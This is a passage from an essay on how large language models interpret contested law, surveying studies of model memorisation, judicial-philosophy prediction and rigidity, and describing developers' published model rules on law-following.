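Models may also be consistent because they remember the case. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, gave ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the facts of 110 divided Supreme Court cases and a yes-or-no question about each. The models' answers matched the Court's 91% of the time on average. Always choosing the more common answer would have matched 57% of the time. Zheng and colleagues think the models mostly recalled the Court's decisions, and do not credit the result to legal insight.

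Each model then described a justice's legal philosophy on 14 scales, such as text versus purpose, based on that justice's earlier opinions. The model received this profile without the justice's name and predicted the justice's answer in a new case.

| | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the justice who wrote for the Court | 90.9% | 82.9% |
| Matches the justice who wrote the dissent | 9.1% | 40.6% |
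| Overall | 50.0% | 61.7% |

Without a profile, overall accuracy has to be 50%, because the two justices in each case gave opposite answers and the model received the same question for both. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest accuracy with a profile, at 71%. Random changes to the answers would have lowered accuracy on one side as much as they raised it on the other, so the models must have been using some of the information about legal philosophy.

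So a current model's answer to a hard case depends partly on which philosophy its instructions describe. This supports Cox's worry about designers who pick one theory of law and build it in, but it does not show which theory is correct. The models were also predicting other people's answers, and they might do that well yet reason quite differently when giving their own.

### Precedent without sympathy

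Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Sympathy did influence the human judges at the margins, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

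Posner described a second experiment, on which state's or country's law should govern a dispute. The models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while the judges were inconsistent and sometimes erred. But an experimenter can count mistakes only if the rules give an answer, so the result is little evidence about hard cases.

Posner was not sure that the models' rigidity was a strength. He observed that law students also apply rules rigidly, and few people would want them as judges. He thought models learn only the "official story" of law from published opinions. If so, a model may be better suited to the own-reading approach than to prediction, because a forecast that leaves out sympathy will be wrong whenever sympathy changes a real judge's decision.

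Newer models do not all err on the rigid side. *JusticeAxis* (2026) classes a model's judgments by whether they come closest to a reference judgment, to rigid rule-following, or to discretion with no legal basis:

| Model | Closest to the reference | Too rigid | Ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 93.8% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.6% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
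| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.4% | 11.7% | 21.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.4% | 20.3% | 45.3% |

The best models seldom departed from the reference judgment. The weaker models, which were open-weight, more often invented a basis for their decisions than applied a rule too rigidly. The scoring is based on the assumption that the reference judgment is correct, so the scores measure how closely a model agrees with its examiners. They don't show whether a contested case has a right answer.

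### Telling the explanations apart

An experimenter could separate noise, wording and training from the effect of the law itself, though it would take several steps.

A researcher testing a model on contested legal questions would start with an invented ordinance, because the model's training data can't contain rulings on it. She would then ask each question many times in identical words before rewording it. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of 25 models on tasks outside law, recommends this sort of baseline. Without it, a model whose answers vary at random will look sensitive to wording.

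Suppose a model says that the robot may cross with probability *a* under one wording and probability *b* under another. The chance that two answers agree is:

- *a*² + (1 − *a*)² if both come from the first wording
- *b*² + (1 − *b*)² if both come from the second
- *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) if one comes from each

The average of the first two minus the third equals (*a* − *b*)², which is the agreement lost to rewording. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.4, answers to the same wording agree 60% of the time on average, and answers to different wordings agree 44% of the time. Rewording therefore lowers agreement by 16 percentage points. The other 40 points of disagreement are noise, which the experimenter would have attributed to the rewording if she had skipped the repetitions.

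Next, the experimenter would change the law. In one version of the park materials, the city licenses motorised ice-cream carts. In another, a court has already fined the owner of a slow cleaning robot. Lawyers would expect the first to help the delivery robot's case and the second to hurt it, and the answers of a model that responds to the legal materials should shift accordingly. Renaming the city alone should not change its answers.

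Finally, she would put the same materials to models from several developers and to lawyers who work separately. The possible results point to different explanations:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Answers vary even when the words are identical | Noise in the model |
| Answers are steady until the wording changes | Sensitivity to wording |
| Each model is steady, but different developers' models disagree | Training, or different theories of law |
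| Models agree, but ignore changes to the law | A shared habit from training |
| Models and lawyers agree, and both respond to changes in the law | The legal materials favour one answer |
| Models and lawyers respond to changes in the law, but remain split on the original case | A hard case |

None of the experiments above includes all these steps. Even if one did, the result in the last row would not settle the dispute between Dworkin and his critics, because a lasting split is compatible with both views. The result in the second-to-last row would be more useful to a designer, because it would identify questions on which an agent could reasonably act without asking anyone.

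An experimenter would also have to avoid creating the agreement she was looking for. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which He and colleagues applied lawyers' canons of interpretation to an AI constitution, found that a panel of models agreed more often after the researchers rewrote ambiguous rules or told the models how to interpret them. Those changes are a sensible way to make agents predictable, but the added agreement came from them rather than from the original rules.

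### What developers tell their models

AI developers publish rules for their models' behaviour, and these rules say more about obeying the law than about working out what it requires.

The 2025 editions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, state that a model must not engage in illegal activity, whether by producing illegal content or by taking illegal actions itself. In clear cases, a model that obeys this rule would resemble a law-following AI, but the rule gives no method for deciding whether a doubtful act is illegal. The Model Spec separately tells models to weigh the downsides of a wrong assumption against those of stopping to ask the user. In the park example, asking would be a form of referral, though to the robot's owner rather than the city.

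The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies more on judgment. It lists the rule of law and legitimate authority among many values for Claude to weigh when a request might cause harm. It also holds Claude to the standards of a conscientious professional, who follows relevant laws and raises concerns with the people they work for. Claude is also meant to act as a backstop, as a person's conscience does, if the letter of the law would permit something morally catastrophic. These provisions don't specify whether an agent should trust its own reading of an unclear ordinance or predict how a court would read it.

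However, the constitution does say how Claude should interpret the constitution itself. Where the text is unclear, Claude should adopt the reading that makes the document the most coherent version of itself, given its wording, Anthropic's explanations and Anthropic's views about particular cases. This closely resembles law as integrity, applied to a company's document instead of a country's law. The method is easier to apply to the constitution because its single author can be asked what it meant. An agent that read the park ordinance in the same way would again have to weigh the hazard theory against the access theory.
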